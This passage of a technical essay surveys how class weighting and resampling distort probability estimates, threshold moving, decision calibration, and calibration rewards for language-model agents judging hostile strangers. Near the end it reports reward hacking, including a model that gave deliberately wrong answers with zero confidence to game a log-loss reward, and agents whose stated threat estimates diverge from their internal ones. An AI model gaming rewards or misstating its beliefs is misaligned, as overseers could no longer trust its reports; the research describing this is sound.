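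Phelps and colleagues traced part of the problem to the shape of the inverse formula. In one simulation they kept 3% of the negative examples, equivalent to a weight of about 33. The highest prediction was 0.984 when the forest's trees could consider ten variables at each step and 0.952 when they could consider two. The inverse formula turned these similar predictions into 0.65 and 0.37. The rest of the problem came from the trees, which in some settings were biased towards the rare class. Phelps and colleagues advise against the inverse formula for tree-based models and prefer methods that learn the distortion from data.

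### Measuring the shift

Medical researchers have tested these predictions most thoroughly, because many diseases are rare and doctors use the probabilities themselves. Their main measure is the *calibration intercept*, the amount that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. It is zero for a model without systematic error and negative for one that overestimates risk. If a weight of w raises the log-odds of every prediction by ln w, the intercept should be −ln w. Researchers also report the *calibration slope*, which is 1 for a good model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme in both directions.

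In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) studied logistic regression, which adds up evidence in log-odds. They trained models on data from 2,695 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries and tested them on another 674. Across both groups, 20% of the tumours were malignant. Without resampling, the intercepts were 0.05 and 0.06. After they balanced the classes by discarding benign cases, copying malignant ones or using SMOTE, the intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50. The training data had 4.2 benign cases for every malignant one, so the formula predicts −1.44.

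The models' ability to rank patients barely changed. For every method, the average probability that a model gave a woman with cancer a higher risk than a woman without it was between 0.79 and 0.80. But if doctors had chosen a treatment threshold of 30% or more and applied it to the inflated risks from models trained on balanced data, the results would have been worse than treating nobody, after accounting for the harm of unnecessary treatment.

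Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 situations that differed in the amount of training data, the number of predictors and the share of cases with the disease. They ran each simulation 2,000 times and tested every model on 100,000 new cases. The median intercepts were close to the shift that balancing should cause.

| Share with the disease | Weight implied by balancing | Intercept predicted by −ln w | Median intercept after balancing |
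|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 9 | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 99 | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Adjusting only the intercept afterwards brought nearly all the resampled models back to about zero. The exception was a model with 24 predictors that had, on average, only 25 sick and 25 healthy cases to learn from after the researchers discarded the rest. SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, copying had also made the predictions too extreme, which adjusting the intercept does not correct because it leaves the slope unchanged. Weighting with a known w would be easy to undo in such a simple model, but the inverse would not correct the additional distortion from SMOTE.

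### Trees, forests and other flexible models

The formula should work best for logistic regression, since its predictions are simple shifts and sums in log-odds. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, ran a similar simulation with six learning methods, including random forests and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They used each method without resampling and with each of four kinds of resampling, which gave 30 models. They tested these models in 18 situations, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each.

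When 20% of cases had the disease, the four ordinary methods were well calibrated without resampling. After resampling, all of them overestimated risk except a random forest trained on copied cases. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which balance the classes internally, overestimated risk even on the original data. Their median intercepts were −1.27 and −1.3, close to the −1.39 that the formula predicts. But their slopes were 1.52 and 2.31, so their predictions were also not extreme enough, and subtracting ln w would not have been enough to calibrate them.

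When only 2% of cases had the disease, every model had problems. Without resampling, the four ordinary methods gave calibration curves that varied widely between datasets, although their intercepts centred on zero. Resampling slightly improved how well random forests and support vector machines ranked patients, but worsened XGBoost's ranking. Adjusting the intercept afterwards removed much of the overestimation, but resampled models were still seldom better calibrated than models trained on the original data.

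Carriero and colleagues repeated the comparison with records of 34,098 intensive-care patients, about 17% of whom died within 90 days of admission. All the models trained with a correction for the rarity of death overestimated the risk, including the random forest trained on copied cases. The researchers leave open why it had been well calibrated in the simulations.

The newest results come from *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), which retrained a range of medical models on ten real datasets covering about 606,000 patients. It balanced the classes in the training data, changed nothing else, and tested the models on patients in the original class proportions. The table compares some of the resulting intercepts with −ln w, the value that balancing implies.

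| Task and model | Predicted by −ln w | Original data | Discarding | Copying | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
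| Low blood sugar in intensive care, random forest | −3.97 | −2.73 | −3.66 | −2.68 | −2.72 |

Discarding common cases moved the intercept close to the predicted value in every row. Copying rare cases did so only in the first three rows. It had less than a third of the expected effect on the gradient-boosting model, which also builds trees one after another, and almost none on the random forest. This is probably because a tree with enough branches can give a single training case its own branch, where the prediction is the same whether the data contain one copy of that case or fifty. Discarding common cases leaves fewer of them to outweigh the rare ones, so it affects every kind of model.

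TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, gave an even more unexpected result when predicting high ketone levels in people with diabetes. Discarding moved its intercept from 0.07 to −1.31, as predicted, but copying moved it to 0.61, which means the model underestimated the risk. Applying the inverse after copying would have made that underestimate worse.

The formula does not explain every result. For forecasts of weekly episodes of low blood sugar, it predicts an intercept of −2.24 after discarding, given the stated class proportions, but XGBoost's was −1.02. Training on the original data does not guarantee accurate probabilities either. The random forest in the table had a slope of 0.11 without any resampling, so its predictions were far too extreme. A logistic regression for death from heart disease had an intercept of −3.30 before any resampling. Balancing would cause about the same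 intercept at that death rate, so the original model may already have weighted the classes.

Across all the datasets, balancing barely changed how the models ranked patients and, on average, did not improve the ranking. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, rose by a median of 0.03 to 0.08. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes, but they suggest that a milder correction might distort probabilities less. The formula supports this, since a weight of 3 shifts log-odds half as much as a weight of 9.

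*Implications of resampling data* reports that resampled models found more of the positive cases, and argues that they can be useful in a clinic even though they overestimate risk. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* treats the distortion as a known side effect, attributing intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91 to its own aggressive correction for the rarity of death, though its test data included only 13 deaths.

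### Weights that fade in deep networks

The derivation assumed that the program meets many strangers who look alike, some hostile and some peaceful. A large neural network may instead tell all its training examples apart and memorise each label. The share of enemies among strangers identical to a given example is then either 1 or 0. For these shares, the formula gives q = 1 and q = 0 respectively for every w, so the weight does not affect the best prediction for any training example.

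The network's predictions for new strangers then depend on how training fills the gaps between the examples. Earlier work on simple linear models had shown that when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, long training moves it to the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same happens in realistic networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. The 17 differently weighted versions agreed with one another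 on 82% of test pictures on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. These figures are not directly comparable, because each weighted version's answer was a majority vote of nine networks, which tends to raise agreement.

The weights kept some of their effect when Byrd and Lipton added L2 regularisation, which penalises large values inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect. The weights also had some effect in a deeper network with batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, but this disappeared when the researchers removed batch normalisation. The weights' effect therefore depended on technical settings that people normally choose for reasons unrelated to the cost of a miss.

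Discarding examples of one class changed the network's answers, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. This agrees with the medical results, in which copying cases sometimes had no effect on flexible models, but discarding cases always did.

Two details limit what follows for threat estimates. Byrd and Lipton counted how often the network chose each label, which shows where its predictions crossed 0.5 but not whether its probabilities were accurate. Also, when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Engineers usually train it on such a task for only three or four passes. If training stops earlier, the network may still have much of the distortion.

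Later work has mostly confirmed and explained the result. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect of weights diminishes once a network can separate its training data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still affect how well a network handles new cases when training stops after a limited number of steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on artificial data and on images with unequal class sizes, and again found a strong early effect that faded.

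The effect persists when a neural network has not memorised its training data, as appears to be the case for the network that Andersen and colleagues trained on diabetes data. Copying cases moved its intercept by 1.62, close to the predicted 1.82. The data came from a survey of 253,680 people, and many respondents with similar answers presumably differed in whether they had diabetes, so the network could not easily have memorised them all. Its calibration slope of 0.91 on the original data also suggests that it had not.

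Even an engineer who knows the weight therefore has to measure the distortion on data with hostile and harmless cases in their natural proportions. Suppose a network trained with w = 9 gives some strangers a 0.5 probability of being hostile. If the weight had its full effect, the true probability is 10%. If the effect faded and the network is otherwise accurate, the true probability is 50%, and correcting for the weight would wrongly lower the estimate to 10%. That is the threshold below which the agent trusts a stranger, so it would be close to trusting a group in which half are hostile.

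## Moving the threshold after training

An engineer can make an agent cautious without the inflated estimates of cost-weighted training by using *threshold moving*, which leaves the trained probabilities as they are and changes only the probability at which the agent acts. The main argument for it, given in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024), is that if predictions are calibrated, the engineer can account for how bad each type of error is after training.

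### The procedure

The engineer first trains the program with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss or squared error, on unweighted examples in their natural proportions. The engineer then checks calibration on held-out data, which are labelled cases the program did not see in training. This involves grouping strangers with similar estimates and comparing each group's average estimate with the share who were hostile. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

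If the gaps are too large, the engineer recalibrates the program by learning a correction from additional held-out data. There are three common methods.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression whose only input is the program's estimate. It learns just two numbers, so it works with little data. But Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) that Platt scaling can leave estimates miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because the right correction may not be a logistic curve.

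Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting correction that never falls as the estimate rises. The correction is shaped like a staircase and can follow any rising shape, but fitting it takes more data.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, and *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes how to choose T by minimising log loss on held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this simple method was often the most effective for the networks of its time. But temperature scaling cannot undo cost-weighting. An estimate of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% whatever T is, but if the program was trained with a weight of 9, that estimate should be lowered to 10%. Platt scaling can make this correction if its input is the log-odds, because it also learns a constant to add.

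The engineer computes the threshold from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the agent acts on it. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, so the agent trusts a stranger it estimates has a 4% chance of being hostile. If the engineer then learns that a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.01 and the agent protects itself against the same stranger, though its estimate is still 4%. An engineer who had trained the program with a weight of 9 and used a cut-off of 0.5 would have to retrain it with a weight of 99 or lower the cut-off to 0.083, a figure that depends on the old weight.

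### Calibration near the threshold

An estimate affects the agent's decision only by falling above or below the threshold, so a program's average calibration error can be a poor guide to how well the agent will do. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Program A estimates a 90% chance of hostility for a fifth of strangers, when only 70% of them are hostile, and is accurate about everyone else. Its expected calibration error is 0.04, but it causes no wrong decisions because 90% and 70% are both above the threshold. Program B estimates a 5% chance for a tenth of strangers, when 15% of them are hostile, and is otherwise accurate. Its expected calibration error is only 0.01, but the agent trusts all these strangers, at an average loss of 1.35 each, compared with 0.85 if it had protected itself.

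Moving the threshold changes which errors matter. At a threshold of 0.01, program B's mistake is harmless because 5% and 15% are both above it. Estimating 0.5% when the true probability is 2% is harmless at a threshold of 0.1 but causes misses at 0.01. An engineer who changes the cost ratio can therefore keep the estimates, but has to check them again around the new threshold.

This takes a lot of data when the threshold is low. If 1% of n comparable strangers are hostile, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). For a standard error of 0.2 percentage points,

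n = 0.0099 / 0.002² = 2,475,

and only about 25 of these strangers would be hostile. Checking a 10% estimate with the same relative precision, a standard error of 2 points, takes 225. "Comparable" means that the program gave them all an estimate near 1%. If it does so for one stranger in ten, the engineer needs nearly 25,000 labelled strangers, and may have trouble getting them if the agent avoids the strangers it suspects.

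Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure suited to such decisions, called Cutoff Calibration Error. For every range of estimates, they multiply the gap between the average estimate and the share of strangers who are hostile by the share of all strangers in that range. The error is the largest of these products. They prove that if it is small, no other cut-off on the same estimates would do much better than the one computed from the losses for a miss and a false alarm. If those two losses are scaled to add up to 1, changing the cut-off can reduce the average loss by at most twice the error.

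In the running example the two costs add up to 10, so an error of 0.01 allows an avoidable loss of up to 0.2 per stranger. With a cost ratio of 99 they add up to 100, and the same error allows a loss of up to 2. An upper limit of 2 is useless, because an agent that protects itself against everybody never loses more than 1 per stranger.

Rossellini and colleagues also prove a bound for isotonic regression, but it is too loose to help much in practice. With 95% confidence, the Cutoff Calibration Error after recalibrating on n cases is at most about 35/√n, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about 12.5 million cases. The bound covers the worst possible data, so real results should usually be far better, but the engineer still has to test them. The usual expected calibration error is a stronger guarantee if it is truly small, because it then rules out gains from any other way of acting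 on the estimates. But nobody can estimate it reliably for a program whose estimates vary continuously, because hardly any two strangers get exactly the same estimate.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) examines whether the threshold should move when some miscalibration is unavoidable. In the running example, suppose that any estimate may be off by up to 2 percentage points and that the agent wants to limit how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. The threshold is 10%, and an estimate of 9% means the true chance is between 7% and 11%. Within that range, trusting could be up to 0.1 worse than protection, while protection could be up to 0.3 worse than trusting, so the agent should still trust.

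With a threshold of 0.01 the answer changes, because a probability cannot fall below zero. An estimate of 0.5% means a true chance of 0% to 2.5%. Trusting could turn out 1.5 worse than protecting, while protecting could turn out at most 1 worse than trusting, so the agent should protect itself. The same calculation favors protection for every estimate above zero, so estimates this rough are useless to such an agent at a cost ratio of 99. If an agent knows how likely each error is, it can average over the errors, and its threshold does not change.

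### Computed and tuned thresholds

Engineers can also choose a threshold without the formula by trying every possible threshold on held-out cases and keeping the one with the lowest total loss. This works even if the estimates are inflated, provided they rank strangers correctly.

However, a tuned threshold depends on both the costs and the program's errors, so an auditor cannot work out the cost ratio from it, and the estimates remain unfit for any other use. Tuning is also unreliable when hostile strangers are rare. At a cost ratio of 99, missing one hostile stranger in the held-out data counts as much as 99 false alarms, so a single case can change the best threshold a lot.

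Many researchers tune the cut-off for F1 instead of for the harm that errors do. F1 is a score that combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of enemies caught. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) points out that even for calibrated estimates, the cut-off that gives the best F1 is half of that F1. A program whose best F1 is 0.84 therefore gets a cut-off of 0.42, however harmful a miss is. It would get a cut-off of 0.1 only if it were so poor that its best F1 was 0.2.

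In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) tuned cut-offs for F1 on 45 classification tasks and found that the gain was almost unrelated to calibration error (a correlation of −0.09). This may be because tuning for F1 moves the cut-off away from 0.5 even when the model is perfectly calibrated. We can therefore learn little from the result about thresholds computed from costs. The gain was largest, 0.12, when there were 15 to 40 common cases for each rare one, and fell to 0.045 when there were more than 100. Musayev suspects that the validation data had too few rare cases at those higher ratios to locate the best cut-off, but did not test this.

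Tuning the threshold is most useful when a program meets a new population. Jev, the program that *Just Ask Jev* describes, estimates the probability that an AI system has shown an alignment failure, roughly a departure from what its developers intended. Its expected calibration error was only 0.047 across all benchmarks pooled, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Perfect calibration would have given 0.074 there by chance. Jev usually ranked cases well but misjudged how common failures were, by a median of 12.5 percentage points. A threshold computed from how bad each kind of error is would rely on that misjudged base rate.

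Fitting the cut-off on ten labelled cases raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, and using more labels raised it to 0.822. But on validated labels the default cut-off of 0.5 did at least as well as a fitted one (0.721 against 0.694), so part of the apparent benefit may come from fitting the cut-off to errors in the labels.

### When the model is too simple

The best argument for cost-weighting concerns models too simple to fit the true probabilities everywhere. Ordinary training may leave such a model wrong at the threshold. Suppose strangers can show up to two warning signs.

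| Warning signs | Share of strangers | Share of these who are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1% |
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 20% | 80% |

The program can apply only one test to each stranger, either for any warning sign or for both, and it gives everyone with the same result the same estimate. Testing for both signs gives an average log loss of 0.28, and testing for any sign gives 0.31, so ordinary training selects the test for both. The program then gives an estimate of 80% for strangers with two signs and 5.75% for everyone else.

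These estimates are perfectly calibrated. But with a threshold of 0.1, the agent trusts everyone with one warning sign, a fifth of whom are hostile, and loses 0.45 per stranger on average. If the program had checked for at least one sign, its estimates would have been 1% and 50%, and the agent would have lost 0.25.

Weighting hostile examples by 9 makes training choose the question about any sign instead, because its weighted log loss is 0.84, compared with 0.94 for the question about both signs. The trained program gives inflated estimates of 8.3% and 90%, which the inverse formula turns back into 1% and 50%. Weighted training followed by recalibration therefore produces calibrated estimates and better decisions than ordinary training.

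It does so only near the chosen threshold. Suppose the agent also has to decide whom to expel, and both errors carry a loss of 1. On this decision, the program trained without weights has an average loss of 0.09 per stranger. The weighted program's average loss is 0.21, because it does not distinguish strangers with one sign from those with two. A program that can use both questions gets the better of the two results on each decision, so improving the model, where possible, is better than weighting it.

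Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe a way to aim a simple model at one threshold without distorting what it learns. They show that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of simpler losses, each of which penalises wrong decisions at a single cut-off c. A weight function ω(c) describes how much each cut-off counts. For squared error all cut-offs count equally, while for log loss ω(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which emphasises cut-offs near 0 and 1. A tailored rule concentrates the weight near the cut-off that matters, for example with

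ω(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1), where α / (α + β) is the threshold.

For a threshold of 0.1, an engineer could set α at 2 and β at 18, or use larger numbers in the same ratio for a sharper focus. The rule is still proper, so it does not reward inflated estimates.

Weighted log loss followed by the inverse formula is a mild version of such a rule. With ordinary log loss, a small error in a stranger's log-odds increases the loss most when the true chance is 50%. With a weight of w, it does so when the true chance is 1/(1 + √w), which is 25% for a weight of 9.

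Buja and colleagues tested tailoring on 4,000 simulated cases in which the boundary for each probability was a straight line at a different angle. Logistic regression produces only parallel boundaries, and its 30% boundary ran roughly parallel to the true 50% boundary. A regression tailored to 30% came close to the true 30% boundary.

The gain on real data was smaller. Buja and colleagues compared ordinary and tailored regressions on diabetes records of 724 Pima women, using 200 random splits of the data for each method. When errors were weighted by their harm, the tailored model did clearly better at a threshold of 0.95, but the difference was borderline at 0.9, and it did slightly worse at 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 suits decisions where a false alarm is 19 times as harmful as a miss. Guarding against enemies calls for a low threshold, because a miss is the worse error, and they did not report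 this test for low thresholds. They expect flexible models to gain less. Sharply tailored losses can also be harder to minimise, because training may settle on a solution that is not the best one.

### Comparisons on the same data

Musayev's 45 tasks allow a direct comparison of threshold tuning with resampling. The table gives the average gain in F1 over the same type of model trained on the original data and used with a cut-off of 0.5.

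| Model | Tuned threshold only | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

SMOTE had a higher average gain than moving the threshold alone, 0.076 against 0.059, but only because of the neural network. For the other three models, moving the threshold alone did better, with an average gain of 0.067. Combining it with class weights reduced that average to 0.055.

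Musayev warns against trusting any single dataset. Random forests gained the most from threshold tuning over the 45 tasks, but one gained nothing from it on a well-known set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The 45 tasks have a weakness too, since 30 are synthetic and the other 15 come from only three sources.

*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of faults in a space launcher, also supports threshold moving. Moving the threshold gave the best classification and left calibration unchanged, while weighting and resampling classified about as well but made calibration worse.

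Liu (2026) tested resampling followed by recalibration in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. The table averages results from random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. The ranking score is how often a model rates a positive case above a negative one.

| Method | Expected calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
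| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Copying rare cases | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Discarding common cases | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

The recalibrated models have by far the lowest calibration error, but this does not show that resampling helped. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, which might have improved just as much. Liu describes the hybrid's loss in ranking as negligible, at 0.002 relative to the original model. Relative to SMOTE alone, the loss is 0.019, which wipes out SMOTE's gain. Part of the reason is that recalibration used 30% of the training data. The inverse formula needs no extra data, but it did not repair calibration after SMOTE.

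Discarding cases did the most damage on a dataset with 34 positive cases out of 2,417, where the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set, because another balanced sample of about 50 cases did equally badly. But that sample had the same artificial base rate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the base rate from the effect of the small sample size.

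One result from Andersen and colleagues suggests that resampling can improve what a model learns. On 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements, discarding common cases raised a random forest's ranking score from 0.88 to 0.91, although a second measure focused on the rare cases fell from 0.22 to 0.19. They still recommend training on the original data and adjusting the threshold, but did not test that approach.

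The hybrid is therefore worth trying when a model is simple or ranks cases poorly, provided the engineer also recalibrates an unweighted model and compares the losses from the two models' decisions. Neither Musayev nor Liu made this comparison.

### Decision calibration

A program's maker often does not know who will use its estimates or how much harm errors will do. The problem is harder when there are more than two possibilities, such as when a stranger may be a friend, a thief or a spy. The program then gives a list of probabilities, and the amount of data needed to check every possible list grows exponentially with the number of possibilities.

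Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose checking only what could affect someone's decision. They call a program *decision calibrated* for a set of users if each user can correctly calculate, from the estimates alone, the average loss from following their own best rule or any other user's. In symbols,

E[loss(predicted outcome, rule)] = E[loss(actual outcome, rule)]

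for every loss and rule in the set. With only friends and enemies, and users whose cost ratios are 9 and 1, it is enough that the average estimate is right among strangers below 0.1, above 0.1, below 0.5 and above 0.5.

So no user can do better by borrowing another user's rule. Zhao and colleagues prove that if users choose among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially. Their algorithm divides the estimates into groups, one for each action, and searches for the division that reveals the largest average errors. It then corrects each group by its average error and searches again. If strangers rated below 10% have an average estimate of 4% but 7% of them are hostile, it adds 3 percentage points to each of those estimates. This moves some of them across the threshold, so the algorithm has to repeat the search.

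Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network that distinguishes seven skin conditions with about 90% accuracy. A hospital that used the network's estimates to decide whom to treat would generally have had much greater losses than it expected. After recalibration, expected and actual losses almost matched. In a test with 500 randomly generated loss functions and three actions, the gap between expected and actual losses shrank within about five rounds, but actual losses fell only slightly. The benefit was smaller on a task with 1,000 kinds of image. They caution that their guarantee applies to averages over many cases, not to any individual.

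*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can still require too much computation, even when users have only two actions. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that when decision calibration is approximate, users' loss from trusting the estimates grows in proportion to the calibration error and the number of actions. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) extends the theory to losses that are not linear in the outcome.

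For two possible outcomes, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed measuring the most loss that any user could avoid by acting on the estimates differently, however harmful each kind of error is to that user. Rossellini and colleagues object that nobody can reliably estimate this quantity when a program's estimates vary continuously. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* therefore limits how users may reinterpret the estimates. If a higher estimate must always count as a higher risk, the measure is closely tied to calibration over ranges of estimates, which engineers can test. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) seeks a testable measure without that limit. An agent that only chooses between trusting strangers and guarding against them hardly needs such a measure, since it has no reason to trust them at an estimated risk of 5%, guard against them at 8% and trust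 them again at 12%.

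## Threat estimates in language-model agents

Threshold moving requires a program that outputs a probability. A language model working as an agent may output only an action, such as opening an attachment or refusing a request, and its developers may train it only on how those actions turn out. Such training does not reward an accurate threat estimate, even if the model writes one before it acts.

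### Why outcome rewards leave the estimate free

Suppose a language model writes down the probability that a stranger is hostile and then either trusts the stranger or takes precautions. Its developers train it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. The reward is −9 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct choice.

Suppose a stranger has a 20% chance of being hostile. One version of the model writes 20% and takes precautions because its cut-off is 10%, while another writes 69% and does the same because its cut-off is 50%. The two versions always make the same decision and so earn the same reward. Training therefore cannot favour either, and which one emerges depends on the model's earlier tendencies and on chance. A third version could write 1% for everybody, ignore the number when choosing, and still earn as much.

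An auditor can look for a threat estimate in three places. The *stated estimate* is the probability in the model's output. The *internal estimate* is a probability researchers read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The *implied estimate* is the probability that would justify the model's choices, given the costs.

A model's stated threat estimate, the estimate decoded from its activations and the estimate implied by its actions can all differ. The stated estimate might be 5% while the decoded one is 25%. If the model takes precautions against a stranger when a missed threat would be nine times as bad as a needless precaution, but trusts the same stranger when it would be only four times as bad, its implied estimate is between 10% and 20%. This range assumes that the model understood how bad each error would be and tried to minimise the expected harm.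 If it didn't, an auditor can't identify its estimate from its behaviour alone, because many combinations of belief and perceived harm explain the same behaviour, a problem McKay and Efferson described.

Researchers usually obtain internal estimates with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's activations. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many probes need labelled examples, which bring in outside information and make it harder to treat the result as the model's own belief. A probe trained on strangers' true identities finds whatever in the activations predicts hostility, whether or not the model uses it. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers would have to alter that part of the activations and see if the model's choices change. Cost-weighted training would also inflate a probe's estimates,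 as it would any other classifier's.

### Calibration and exam-style grading

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This result is old and covers one model and one kind of question, but it showed early on that post-training can make good estimates worse.

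*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the remaining overconfidence to the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. An agent graded this way on its judgments of strangers would learn to call each one hostile or peaceful, whichever was more likely, and would gain nothing by adding that it was unsure.

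### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Developers can protect the stated estimate from bias by adding a proper scoring rule to the reward. With the stranger who has a 20% chance of being hostile, both versions of the model take precautions and lose 0.8 on average. Adding the squared penalty that experimenters use to get honest probabilities from people raises the average loss to 0.96 for the version that writes 20% and to 1.20 for the version that writes 69%. Both still act alike, but training now favours the version that writes 20%.

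Mehul Damani and colleagues applied this idea to question answering in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

If an answer has probability c of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating q = c. That reward is then c − c(1 − c) = c², which rises with c, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For the stranger above, answering "peaceful" with 80% confidence gives an average reward of 0.64, while answering "hostile" with 69% confidence gives −0.20.

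The choice of scoring rule turns out to be delicate. Replacing the squared penalty with log loss gives an honest model an average reward of

c + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c),

which is negative whenever c is below about 65%. The model can do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns exactly zero. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy task. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the squared penalty answered 34.4% of questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

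*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that the squared penalty never exceeds 1, while log loss has no limit. If developers doubled the weight on the squared penalty, an honest model's average reward would be c(2c − 1), which is negative when c is below 50%, so deliberately wrong answers would again score higher on hard questions. Developers who care more about calibration than accuracy might well be tempted to raise that weight.

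*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids the problem while keeping a logarithmic reward. The model first gives its answer, and training then scores only the confidence it attaches to that answer, so the model cannot gain by answering badly. The method does not improve the answers. This may suit threat estimates better, because the question is already fixed and the model only has to estimate the probability that a stranger is hostile.

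Later methods are mostly variations on the same formula. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward for correctness minus a squared penalty, but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards in which the bonus for a correct answer depends on the stated confidence. It reports reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, both in theory and on practical datasets.

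All these methods reward the number the model states. None of them makes the model act on it.

### Putting the cost in the instruction

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how bad an error is. Their suggested instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is the *confidence target*. It then explains that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). If the answer has a probability c of being right, answering earns

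c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, which does not fit their formula.)

A target of 0.9 reproduces the running example, in which trusting a stranger, compared with taking precautions, gains 1 if the stranger is peaceful and loses 9 if not. The agent should trust only when it is more than 90% confident that the stranger is peaceful, meaning its threat estimate is below 10%. A user who considers trusting a hostile stranger worse than a loss of 9 can raise the target without changing the model's estimate.

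Wu and colleagues had already tried to train a model this way, putting randomly chosen targets in the prompt, but the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a calculation in the training method. The method has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward for those answers from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation.

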